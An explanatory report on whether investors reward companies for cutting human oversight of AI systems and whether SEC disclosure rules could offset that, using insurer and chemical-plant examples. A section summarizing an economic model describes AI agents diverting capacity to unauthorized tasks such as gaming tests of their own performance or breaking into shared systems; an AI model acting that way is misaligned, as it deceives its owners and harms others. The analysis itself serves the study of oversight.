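# Whether investors reward removing human oversight of AI, and whether disclosure rules can change that

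## Human oversight, company valuation and securities disclosure

Companies use AI systems for work that employees used to do, such as answering customers and deciding whether to pay insurance claims. Many also pay people to oversee these systems. Human oversight means that people have the information, time and authority to approve, stop or correct an AI system's actions. A company that drops it cuts costs immediately, while the harm from unchecked errors may come years later or fall on someone else.

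Do investors reward publicly traded companies for removing human oversight of AI, by valuing them more highly and paying more for their shares? If so, could securities disclosure (the information companies must by law publish for investors) counteract that reward by making companies report their operational risks, their AI incidents and how much of their work runs without a person in charge?

### Three forms of oversight

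An insurer might use AI to settle claims for damaged cars. A customer sends photographs, and the system estimates the repair cost, checks the policy and proposes a payment.

The insurer can require an adjuster, the employee who decides what a claim is worth, to approve each payment before the system pays it. This is usually called a human in the loop. Or the insurer can rely on live monitoring, where the system pays on its own while staff watch and can halt a payment or shut the system down (a human on the loop). It can also check after the system pays, by having an auditor review a sample of settled claims each month for mistakes and have the system corrected (a human over the loop).

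Each form of oversight has a weakness. Approval gives the strongest control, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but it is slow, and reviewers with too many cases begin to rubber-stamp them. Monitoring keeps most of the system's speed but depends on reviewers' vigilance, which fades. Later review can handle any volume but finds harm to individuals late. A customer whose claim the system wrongly refused in March may not learn of the error until May, or may never learn of it if the claim was not in the sample. Sensible designs therefore combine these forms according to the stakes. An insurer might require approval for payments above $10,000 and for vulnerable customers, monitor everything else, and audit a sample of all cases.

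Human approval becomes harder to maintain as AI systems do more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that nobody can approve every step of an AI agent that plans and acts across a long task. Monitors need a signal that separates the agent's bad actions from merely unusual ones, and auditors need a record of what it did.

Some researchers use the word "oversight" more narrowly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person in the loop is part of the process, which produces nothing without that person, whereas an overseer stands outside the process and can correct it. The distinction matters because people who work too closely with a system may lose the independence they need to judge it. But the wider sense is more useful for judging companies, because an insurer that abolishes its approval step loses a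 safeguard whatever the step is called.

### Cutting jobs and losing oversight

Job cuts and loss of human oversight can each happen without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both lower the wage bill and companies announce only the job cuts.

Suppose our insurer closes the call center where 300 people recorded accident details and has an AI voice agent take the calls instead. If the adjusters who approve payments keep their jobs, workload and authority, the insurer has cut many jobs but kept its human oversight. Travelers, a large US insurer, may be doing something similar. In January 2026 its chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told analysts that the claim call center population was "down by a third" and that four centers would become two (Carrier Management, 2026). A voice agent now takes first reports of claims by phone. Customers can still reach a live specialist at any point,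 according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). These changes concern the intake of claims, and it remains unclear who approves the payments.

Another of Schnitzer's figures comes closer to measuring the automation level, meaning how much of an operation runs without a person approving, monitoring or correcting it. More than half of all claims to Travelers are eligible for straight-through processing, in which software handles a claim from report to payment. Customers choose that option about two-thirds of the time, so it covers a third of all claims or somewhat more. This share still doesn't establish the automation level, because an insurer can monitor the payments or audit them later.

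Suppose instead that the insurer lays off nobody but raises each adjuster's quota from 40 claims in an eight-hour day to 240, which cuts the time for each claim from twelve minutes to two. The adjusters still click "approve", but most of the oversight has gone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Any of these can be missing without layoffs. An adjuster who cannot block a payment lacks causal power, and one who sees the proposed sum without the photographs lacks access to the relevant knowledge. An exhausted adjuster may lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may well lack fitting intentions.

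*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Oversight can also fail when people do have authority. The paper cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists at all levels of experience. The EDPS concludes that a decision is in effect automated when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it.

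*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. It warns that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. This makes oversight hard to measure from outside, because a low intervention rate (the share of AI-run tasks in which a person has to step in) may mean either that the system seldom errs or that the reviewers have stopped looking.

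Postings for entry-level claims adjusters have fallen 50% since early 2024, according to *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026). Experienced reviewers start out as junior ones, so an insurer that stops hiring beginners today may have nobody qualified to check its AI's decisions in ten years.

Layoff headlines are currently poor evidence about oversight. Snape (2026), in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*, lists cuts of 2,250 jobs at the broker Acrisure, up to 1,800 in Allianz's travel insurance division, and about 1,000 at ERGO by 2030. These totals don't show how many of the workers approved or checked anything. Job cuts are also a poor sign of success with the technology. Snape cites research by the consultancy Gartner, which found that about 80% of organizations that had piloted or deployed autonomous business technology had reduced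 their workforce. It also found that firms with strong returns had made cuts at almost the same rate as firms with modest or negative returns.

### From a reviewer's wages to the share price

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs in stages. Subtracting the cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of delivering what the company sells, gives gross profit. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Subtracting operating expenses, including sales, administration and research, gives operating profit. Subtracting interest and tax then gives net income, or earnings.

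A reviewer's job determines where their wages appear in the income statement. A software company would normally include wages in cost of revenue for people who check each AI output before the customer receives it, and in operating expenses for people who audit the same system from a central risk department. Saving the same amount in wages from either group raises operating profit equally, but only cuts to the first group raise gross margin.

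Insurers call the cost of handling claims, as distinct from the claims themselves, loss adjustment expense. The American Academy of Actuaries (2017), in an accounting text for US insurers, includes in it the work of estimating losses, paying claims, keeping records and supervising, so the cost of the adjusters who approve the AI's payments, and of their managers, belongs there. Insurers add this expense to the claims and divide the total by premiums to get the loss ratio. They divide their remaining costs by premiums to get the expense ratio. The combined ratio is the sum of the two, and a figure below 100% means that the insurer earns a profit before any investment income.

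Schnitzer made the same point about Travelers, saying that efficiency gains in its claims organization come through loss adjustment expense, "benefiting the loss ratio". Outsiders can easily miss the gains there. A loss ratio can fall because customers had fewer accidents, the insurer raised its prices, it paid less on each claim, or fewer people handled the claims, and an investor cannot tell which from the ratio alone. Some executives do direct attention to the expense itself. Daniel Schreiber, a co-founder of the online insurer Lemonade, urged investors in *Why Incumbents Won’t Catch Up* (2026) to treat a falling ratio of loss adjustment expense to premiums as a sign that AI is doing the work.

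Investors often estimate a share price from earnings by using a valuation multiple, which is a company's value divided by a financial figure such as its earnings. If shares in similar insurers sell for 12 times annual earnings, a buyer may pay about 12 times earnings for shares in our invented insurer. The following example shows what happens when it dismisses 100 reviewers who cost $100,000 each.

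| | With the reviewers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Claims paid | $600m | $600m |
| Loss adjustment expense | $100m | $90m |
| Other expenses | $220m | $220m |
| Profit before tax | $80m | $90m |
| Net income after tax at 25% | $60m | $67.5m |
| Earnings per share (30m shares) | $2.00 | $2.25 |
| Share price at 12 times earnings | $24 | $27 |

In the simplest case, investors reward a saving of $10 million a year by adding $90 million to the company's value. This depends on two assumptions, either of which may be false.

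One assumption is that the claims bill stays at $600 million. If the unchecked system overpays by $10 million a year, the saving disappears and the insurer's own accounts will show the loss. If the system wrongly refuses claims, the bill falls and profit rises further, at least until customers complain or sue. The customers' losses are an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not make the decision.

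The other assumption is that the multiple stays at 12. Investors pay less for earnings they think are risky, and a fall in the multiple to about 10.7 would cancel the whole gain. Whether they lower the multiple depends on what they know, and past accounts are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If dismissing the reviewers adds a one-in-twenty chance each year of an error that costs $300 million, the expected cost is $15 million a year. That is more than the saving, so the decision is bad even for shareholders. Yet there is about a 77% chance that five years pass without such an error, and in each of those years the company looks better run than before.

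### What companies must tell investors

US law gives investors two main documents in which they might learn of such a risk. One is the annual report, Form 10-K, which most US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. According to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the report includes a description of the business, its most significant risks, management's discussion of the results and of known trends that could affect them, and audited financial statements. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report. The SEC sets the topics and may send comments, but it does not vouch for the report's accuracy. Anyone can read the filings on EDGAR, the SEC's public database.

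This form has no obvious place for oversight of AI. The SEC notes that, in practice, the risk factors section covers the risks themselves and not how the company addresses them. Human review is a way of addressing a risk. Management may cover oversight in its discussion of results. These sections are largely principles-based, meaning that the company reports what is important and has no list of required topics that includes AI reviewers. By contrast, the item on mine safety is prescriptive, because it specifies that the companies it applies to must disclose violations.

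Companies use Form 8-K to report events that investors should not have to wait a year to hear about. They must file most of these reports within four business days, according to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*. One trigger is a restructuring plan that brings material charges, such as severance pay for laid-off workers. The guide lists no trigger for a change in who checks an automated system, though a company may report anything it thinks important under "Other Events". Our insurer may well have to file if it closes its call center, but the restructuring trigger would not apply if it multiplied its adjusters' quota by six, because it would pay no severance.

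Much in these rules depends on what counts as "material." The test comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court decision on what a company had to tell shareholders before a vote. A lower court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that the shareholder *would* consider it important. Courts now apply the test to investors' decisions generally. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has asked whether the missing fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information, and it has declined to require proof that the share price moved immediately.

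Materiality therefore depends on the company and its investors. Our insurer's $10 million saving raises its pre-tax profit by an eighth, which a reasonable investor would probably want to know. The same sum would be hard to notice at Travelers, which paid more than $23 billion in claims in 2025. A wrongly refused claim of $4,000 can cause a customer serious hardship and still be immaterial to either insurer. A company must disclose what the forms require, along with any material information whose omission would make its statements misleading, but it does not have to publish a fact merely because it is material.

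Companies also report to supervisors, the public authorities that watch over particular industries, such as state insurance regulators for US insurers and bank examiners for banks. Much of what a supervisor learns stays confidential, so it cannot move a share price. It can still change what the company does, because a supervisor may be able to order the company to fix a problem, while investors can only sell, vote or offer less for the shares. A company can also comply with a legal duty to have human oversight, such as the one the European Union's AI Act imposes for high-risk systems, without telling investors anything.

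### Three positions

There are three main views on whether disclosure to investors is the right remedy. Some argue that investors reward companies for removing human oversight because they see the savings but not the risk, and that new disclosure rules should correct this. Others argue that markets and existing rules are enough, since investors have their own money at stake and the law already covers material facts. A third view is that disclosure cannot protect people outside the company, because even fully informed investors have little reason to count losses that others will bear.

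## The view that investors reward removing oversight and new disclosure rules should correct it

Supporters of new disclosure rules point out that a company's accounts include its reviewers' wages but not the accidents those reviewers prevent. They want companies to publish the missing information, such as how often their AI systems fail and how much of the work runs without a person in charge.

### Reviewers and gross margin

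Venture capitalists were discussing the cost of human reviewers years before today's AI agents. *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that AI companies often had gross margins of 50 to 60%, compared with 60 to 80% or more for companies that sold ordinary software by subscription. The gap came partly from computing, which often took a quarter of revenue or more, and partly from labor. Many companies spent up to 10 or 15% of revenue preparing training data, much of it by hand. Many also had people working alongside the system as it ran, such as content moderators at social media companies and remote operators of self-driving vehicles.

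A young software company often has no earnings on which to base a valuation, so investors look at its gross margin to judge how much of its revenue could one day become profit. Suppose a hypothetical company sells AI-written summaries of legal contracts for $100 million a year. It spends $25 million on computing and $20 million on lawyers who check each summary before the client sees it, so its gross margin is 55%. Without the lawyers, the margin would be 75%, which is typical of an ordinary software business. If investors pay ten times gross profit, removing the lawyers raises the company's value from $550 million to $750 million.

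Casado and Bornstein did not advise founders to do this. They expected people to step in less often as models improved, but thought companies were unlikely to remove them entirely, partly because safety, fairness and trust require meaningful oversight. They also doubted that full automation would raise margins much, because cases handled without a person still incur computing costs. Their margin figures for AI companies came from interviews with several founders, so the figures are better evidence of investors' thinking than of the industry's finances.

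Andreessen Horowitz has since defended companies with low margins. In a post from around the release of GPT-5 in 2025, the firm argued that a low gross margin at one point in time does not show that a business is unsustainable. It told investors to also consider whether customers stay and whether free users start to pay. It expected margins to improve as companies limited their heaviest users, sent easy queries to cheaper models and paid less for computing. The post is about the cost of running models and hardly mentions reviewers. The firm also accepted that investors should value a business less if its margins stay low. Investors may therefore tolerate low margins for a while, but they expect higher ones later, and a company can raise its margins by cutting reviewers.

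### Revenue per employee

Revenue per employee, which is annual revenue divided by the number of employees, is more directly related to job cuts. In September 2025 the market research firm FSInsight predicted that it would become Wall Street's favorite new measure. The firm's article quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who wanted ten times the revenue with 3,600 people instead of 4,100.

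Some companies now present such figures to investors. The payments company Klarna announced in February 2026 that its revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, up 3.6 times since 2022, while its headcount had fallen 49%. Klarna's first-quarter release (2026) put the figure at nearly $1.4 million. Block, also a payments company, prefers gross profit per employee. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'*, reports that its finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, used that figure to explain cutting 4,000 jobs, nearly half the workforce. The figure was about $500,000 in 2019 and $1 million in 2025, and Block expects about $2 million in 2026. Ahuja credits AI tools, which she says have raised output per engineer by 40% since September. But Block expects gross profit to grow by only 18% in 2026, which would lift the figure to about $1.2 million if the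 workforce stayed the same size. The rest of the expected increase would come from having fewer employees.

In *Could you operate your company with half the people?*, the venture investor Tunguz writes that subscription software startups used to bring in about $100,000 of recurring revenue per employee, while some AI startups now bring in $2 million to $4 million. He argues that once competitors show this is possible, other companies will have to match them.

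Revenue per employee leaves out contractors, outsourced support staff, agencies and computing, which all do work that employees used to do, according to GTMnow's *The Revenue Per Employee Metric*, a 2026 newsletter article comparing ten companies. The research group Epoch AI describes the revenue per employee of OpenAI and Anthropic as remarkably high. But Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, and its revenue was only 1.72 times that amount.

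The metric also doesn't measure the quality of review. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has 2,000 employees and $1,000 million in premiums, or $500,000 per employee. If it dismisses 100 adjusters and lets the AI system pay claims alone, the figure rises to about $526,000. It rises by the same amount if the insurer moves those adjusters to an outside contractor, where they keep approving the same payments with the same care. The figure doesn't change if the insurer keeps the adjusters but gives them so many claims that they can only click "approve".

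Salesforce and Klarna both put AI agents into customer support. GTMnow reports that Salesforce cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, but its total headcount still rose 9% and its revenue per employee rose only 26%, compared with 260% at Klarna. A company raises this figure by shrinking its total workforce, no matter which jobs it cuts, so a manager who wants to raise it has no reason to spare the reviewers.

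It is less clear that investors value a company more for having high revenue per employee. In an older post, Tunguz found almost no correlation between revenue per employee and market value (an R² of 0.06, meaning that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other). That comparison predates the current interest in the metric and does not test how a company's share price responds when its revenue per employee rises. Studies of share prices after AI-related job cuts come closer to testing that.

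### What the accident risk is worth

Another hypothetical company uses an AI system to control its chemical plants and employs reviewers to check the system's riskier commands before they take effect. Removing the reviewers would save $5 million a year but raise the yearly chance of a $300 million accident from 1% to 3%. The company would bear 40% of the loss, or $120 million, through repairs, fines and compensation. Workers, neighbors and the public would bear the rest.

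Raising the annual chance of a $120 million loss by two percentage points costs the company an average of $2.4 million a year, so its net gain from removing the reviewers is $2.6 million a year. Leaving tax aside, if investors pay 20 times earnings in either case, the change in the company's value depends on what they know about the added risk.

| | Investors who see only the saving | Investors who also know the risk |
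|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $5m | $5m |
| Added expected loss to the company | not counted | $2.4m |
| Gain in yearly earnings | $5m | $2.6m |
| Added value at 20 times earnings | $100m | $52m |

Better information reduces the reward by $48 million, nearly half, which is enough to change some decisions. If running the plants without reviewers required $70 million of new equipment, uninformed investors would still favor the plan because it would appear to add $30 million of value, while informed investors would reject it because it would destroy $18 million. Without that expense, informed investors would still reward the company for removing the reviewers unless the yearly chance of an accident rose above about 5.2%.

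As in the insurer's case, investors could learn little from a clean record, because the chance of ten years without an accident is about 90% with the reviewers and still 74% without them. They could learn more from events that happen more often. If the reviewers block 200 dangerous commands a year, an investor who knows that number can begin to judge what would happen without them. But once the reviewers leave, nobody blocks anything and the count falls to zero, which an outsider could mistake for an improvement. The company would then have to find its near misses another way, such as from sensor records.

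### Why automating gets cheaper faster than checking

The chemical company is invented, but there is a theoretical reason to expect more companies to face the same choice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI systems can do more and more tasks but people can verify only some of them. Verifying a task means finding out whether its output is correct and is what was intended.

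Each task in the model has two costs. In the simplest version they are:

- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power
- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the truth about an output. It may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment. The delay is a burden because whoever vouches for the output remains responsible until then. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it.

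A company automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. It verifies the output when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on safety for that task. These two decisions divide tasks into four groups, shown here with examples from insurance.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: reading a policy number from a form | Runaway risk zone: pricing cover for illnesses that may appear in 20 years |
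| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a damaged car | Pure tacit zone: choosing which foreign market to enter |

If computing power grows tenfold, the cost of automating each task falls by 90%, but the second formula does not change. Tasks therefore move from the bottom row of the table to the top, and those that are too costly to verify end up in the runaway risk zone. Verification may even become more expensive, because experts gain experience by doing routine work, and a company that automates this work trains fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", and the fall in job postings for entry-level claims adjusters may be an example.

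The model also measures the resulting harm by multiplying the number of tasks that AI agents perform by the share that nobody reliably verifies, and then by the share of those unverified tasks in which the agent departs from what people intended. For example, if a company's agents handle one million tasks, people verify 700,000, and agents go wrong in 5% of the rest, 15,000 failures go undetected. If the company triples the work to three million tasks but can still verify only 700,000, undetected failures rise more than sevenfold, to 115,000.

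Catalini and colleagues argue that companies accept this because the saving is immediate, while the harm comes late, spreads widely and at first falls on others. They warn investors away from companies that automate entry-level work without securing experienced overseers or training new ones, because such companies are "liquidating their future verification capacity into current earnings". If an investor pays 20 times earnings for such a company, the price includes 20 times a gain that the company can make only once.

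This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues do not measure the two costs inside companies. Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that human experience limits verification. They argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because systems built alike share blind spots, and they include a penalty for this in the model. If companies develop AI checkers that fail in different ways from the systems they check, the gap between automating and verifying will be narrower. Better monitoring tools would also narrow it by shortening the feedback delay.

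Their policy advice only partly supports disclosure. Their main remedy is liability, backed by insurance or capital requirements, so that companies pay for the harm they cause. They call for standardized incident reports, records of what AI agents did, and common disclosure formats because insurers cannot price a risk without data. Shareholders could use the same data if companies published it.

### The price of vigilance

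A company that wants to keep its human reviewers must also keep them attentive. As an AI system becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that checking a claim properly takes an adjuster $1 worth of effort and always finds any error. The insurer cannot see how hard the adjuster looked, only whether the final decision was right, so it pays a bonus for each correct decision. If the AI system errs on one claim in ten, an adjuster who approves everything unread loses the bonus on one claim in ten, so a $10 bonus is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the system errs on one claim in 1,000, the bonus must be $1,000, and the insurer would have to pay it on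 almost every claim to get $1 worth of effort each time.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, rational managers may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. A company can also keep its human reviewers without rewarding them for paying attention, which leaves only an illusion of control.

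Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a bonus rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the error rate. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but the cost still rises without limit as errors become rarer. The result covers random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers. It assumes that pay depends only on accuracy and that the company cannot fine workers.

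They also found a solution, which is to plant errors. At the insurer, a manager could insert a mistake into one claim in 20 and pay $20 to any adjuster who catches it. Checking a claim is then worth an average of $1 to the adjuster, no matter how rarely the AI system makes mistakes itself. The bonuses cost the insurer about $1 per claim instead of $1,000. The method works only if adjusters cannot tell planted errors from real ones, and someone has to prepare the planted errors. But it allows a company with a very reliable AI system to afford attentive reviewers.

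Planted errors would also give investors a less ambiguous figure than the intervention rate. The company knows how many errors it planted, so it can calculate the share that reviewers catch, which shows whether they are paying attention.

Reviewers need to keep their skill as well as pay attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how often people must work without decisive help from AI to stay able to take over from it. People learn from the AI system's failures, so they need more of this practice when the system seldom fails. In radiology, where AI performs well, the model implies that doctors would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI. Keeping reviewers skilled would then use up most of the time the system was supposed to save.

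These results show why removing oversight becomes more tempting as AI improves, but they do not show that it is always a mistake. If a wrongly refused claim costs a customer $4,000 and the system makes this error once in 1,000 claims, checking a claim costs $1 and prevents an average of $4 of harm. At one error in 10,000 claims, checking prevents only 40 cents of harm per claim, so the insurer could reasonably stop checking every claim. The argument for keeping reviewers is much stronger where one error can cause a very large loss, as at the chemical plants, and those are also the cases where investors learn least from past results.

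### The Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, recommended that the SEC issue guidance on what companies disclose about AI. This was the nearest thing to an official proposal in the United States. Fourteen members voted in favor, three of them by proxy, while two voted against and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. The recommendation does not bind the SEC, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, told the same meeting that existing rules were enough.

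The committee complained that current disclosures are "uneven and inconsistent". It cited figures, reported in Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. About 60% of these companies regard AI as a material risk, but only 40% disclose information about AI and only 15% disclose anything about how their boards oversee it. The committee blamed, among other things, the lack of an agreed definition of AI, the difficulty of measuring its effect on operations, and uncertainty about what is material.

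It recommended that the SEC require companies to do three things:

- Define what they mean by "artificial intelligence". They could write their own definition or adopt an existing one, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Disclose how the board oversees the deployment of AI, if it does.
- Report how they deploy AI and, where material, its effects on internal operations and, separately, on matters that concern consumers.

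Effects on internal operations would include workforce changes such as job cuts and retraining. For effects on consumers, one of the committee's examples was an airline explaining how AI influences its prices. According to Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee: AI Disclosure Recommendations*, the committee wanted to fit the guidance into Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must put in their filings, rather than create a new set of rules. The committee named the items on a company's business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and management's discussion of results. Companies would have up to a year to prepare.

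The recommendation does not ask companies to report AI incidents or their automation levels. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), a commentary that otherwise welcomes the proposal, criticizes it for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of deploying AI. It also says companies should disclose the effects of AI that competitors, customers and suppliers deploy.

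Under the recommendation, the chemical company would define AI and name the board committee responsible for it. If the amounts were material, it would also report that AI had allowed it to cut jobs and save $5 million a year. It would not have to report how many dangerous commands the reviewers used to block, or what share of commands now take effect without approval. Investors would learn more about the saving, which they could already see in the accounts, but little about the risk. This kind of disclosure could even increase the reward for removing reviewers.

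The disclosure item on boards would not reveal whether people oversee an AI system's individual actions. Directors who supervise a company's AI strategy meet a few times a year and do not approve or stop those actions. A company could truthfully describe an active board committee in the same year that it dismissed everyone who checked the system's commands.

Investors could lower the added value from $100 million to $52 million only if they estimated how much the chance of an accident had risen and how much of the loss the company would bear. Companies may not know these numbers exactly, but they could report incidents and near misses, the share of AI actions that take effect without a person's approval, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A rule would have to name these figures, because companies would rarely report them under a general requirement to disclose material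 information. If a reviewer blocks a dangerous command in time, the company loses nothing, so its managers can easily conclude that a reasonable investor wouldn't need to know about it.

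## The view that markets and existing disclosure rules are enough

Opponents of new disclosure rules point out that shareholders bear much of the loss when a company automates carelessly, so they have reason to pay for checks on automated work before any regulator requires it. US law also already requires companies to tell investors about material risks.

### Why owners might pay for checking

This argument is strongest where errors are frequent and customers notice them. The hypothetical company that sells AI-written contract summaries for $100 million a year could raise its gross margin from 55% to 75% by dismissing the lawyers who check them. But if clients then found mistakes and left, the company would be worse off after losing more than about 27% of its revenue, because a 75% margin on $73 million yields about $55 million, the gross profit it earned before. Its owners don't need a disclosure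 rule to worry about that, and outside investors would soon see the falling revenue in the accounts.

Outsiders also have money at stake. An investor who suspects that a company's savings will not last can sell the shares, or sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. A bank or a liability insurer can ask privately how the company checks its AI system and charge more if the answer is poor. They can tailor their questions to each company, while a regulator has to write a single rule for thousands. The argument is weaker for the chemical company in the earlier example, because its accidents are too rare to affect its results in most years.

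### How prices can restrain an AI agent

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how prices might restrain an AI system even when its owner cannot control it. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

In the basic model, each firm installs some AI capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses part of the capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorized task, such as gaming a test of its own performance. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity. That objective combines the firm's profit with a score from the unauthorized task, and each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the last. The agent therefore diverts capacity up to the point where:

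*share of profit the firm expects to keep × extra profit from one more unit of useful work = extra score from one more unit of diversion*

Suppose agents at every firm start to divert more capacity away from useful work. Employees have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer employees. Because the model fixes the number of workers, wages fall until everyone has a job again. Output and profits fall too. But useful AI work is now scarcer and labour is cheaper, so one more unit of useful work adds more profit than before. That raises the left side of the equation, and the agents move some capacity back to useful work.

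With the values Pinter uses in one illustration, diverting half of all capacity would cut output and wages by about 13% and raise the profit from another unit of useful work by about 74%. Scarcity alone would raise it by 59%, so the fall in wages adds fairly little to the restraint.

In Pinter's model, replacing workers is also separate from losing control of AI. In another illustration, Pinter lets AI take over more tasks, cutting the share that still requires labour from 65% to 55%. Wages fall by 11%, but diversion also falls, from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because useful AI work has become more rewarding. This holds only while firms keep the same AI capacity. If automation leads them to install more, diversion could rise again.

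This only partly supports relying on markets. The restraint comes from wages and, in a version with two industries, from the prices of goods. These prices restrain an AI agent only if its objective includes the firm's profit. They also don't stop a manager from dismissing reviewers to please shareholders.

### Where market discipline fails

Diversion can also hurt other firms, for example if an agent breaks into a system that many of them share. Pinter models this as a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output and becomes more likely as agents divert more. The loss reduces profits but not the agent's score, so a higher chance of loss makes useful work less attractive to the agent relative to diversion. This weakens the discipline from prices.

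The same economy can then settle in very different states, because the more diversion agents expect, the less profit they expect firms to keep, and the more they divert. In Pinter's illustration, diversion of about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity matches what agents expect, although the middle state is unstable. The illustration is extreme, since a common loss destroys 99% of output and has about a 14% chance of happening even in the best state.

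To find more plausible values, Pinter asked four large language models, three times each, about an imagined population of 10,000 software firms. All twelve sets of central answers led to a single state, with 1 to 7% of capacity diverted and a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. The models also supplied worse scenarios, and in two of them that chance was about 68% and 83%. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. Low diversion was also largely an assumption the models supplied, so the exercise mainly tests how much the common risk adds to that diversion.

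Owners can pay for verification in an extended version of the model. At a software firm this might mean hidden tests, which make it harder for the agent to get credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. Pinter finds that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification. When every firm verifies more, useful output grows, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement, and no single owner takes this into account. Without a common risk, people would be slightly better off if all firms cut verification a little. With a common risk, extra verification also makes a loss less likely, so more of it could leave people better or worse off overall.

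Welfare rises if all firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Useful output stays about the same because better control makes up for the smaller capacity, while agents divert less and a shared loss becomes less likely. Owners acting separately do not make this shift because each treats the shared risk as something it cannot change.

More disclosure would not solve this problem, because the owners in the model already know what their agents want and how they will respond. Pinter considers a charge on AI capacity instead. In a one-industry example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best. But in a two-industry example, a charge on one industry raises welfare while a charge on the other lowers it, so a government would need to know a great deal to set the right charges.

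### Existing rules applied to an insurer without reviewers

The other half of the case concerns disclosure law. Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, argued that existing rules allow companies to tell investors how AI affects their results, risks and business model. Those subjects correspond to three items of Regulation S-K, and a separate anti-fraud rule covers false statements.

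The insurer from the earlier examples is a test of this view. It dismissed 100 of its 2,000 employees, and all 100 were adjusters who approved AI-proposed payments. This raised its yearly pre-tax profit by $10 million, to $90 million, but added a one-in-twenty chance each year of a $300 million error.

Item 101, the description of the business, requires a company to describe what it does and, where material, its workforce, including the number of employees and any measures that management uses to run the business. The insurer would probably report 1,900 employees and say that AI handles many claims, but it could do so without revealing that nobody approves the payments.

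Item 105, on risk factors, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky, and the SEC discourages warnings that could apply to any business. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and size. The added risk costs the insurer an average of $15 million a year, a sixth of its profit, and one bad error would wipe out more than three years of profit. The risk is therefore very likely material. But the insurer could write that its AI systems "may make errors that harm our results", which was equally true when adjusters checked every payment. An investor comparing this year's report with last year's might see no change.

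Item 303, which covers management's discussion of results, requires management to explain material changes in the accounts and describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. Management must also focus on matters that could make past results a poor guide to the future. On a natural reading, the insurer should explain that it spent less on handling claims because it employs fewer adjusters. The risk is easier to leave out, because the SEC has described "reasonably likely" as a lower bar than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote", and managers could call a 5% chance remote. Investors would then read about the saving but not the risk that came with it.

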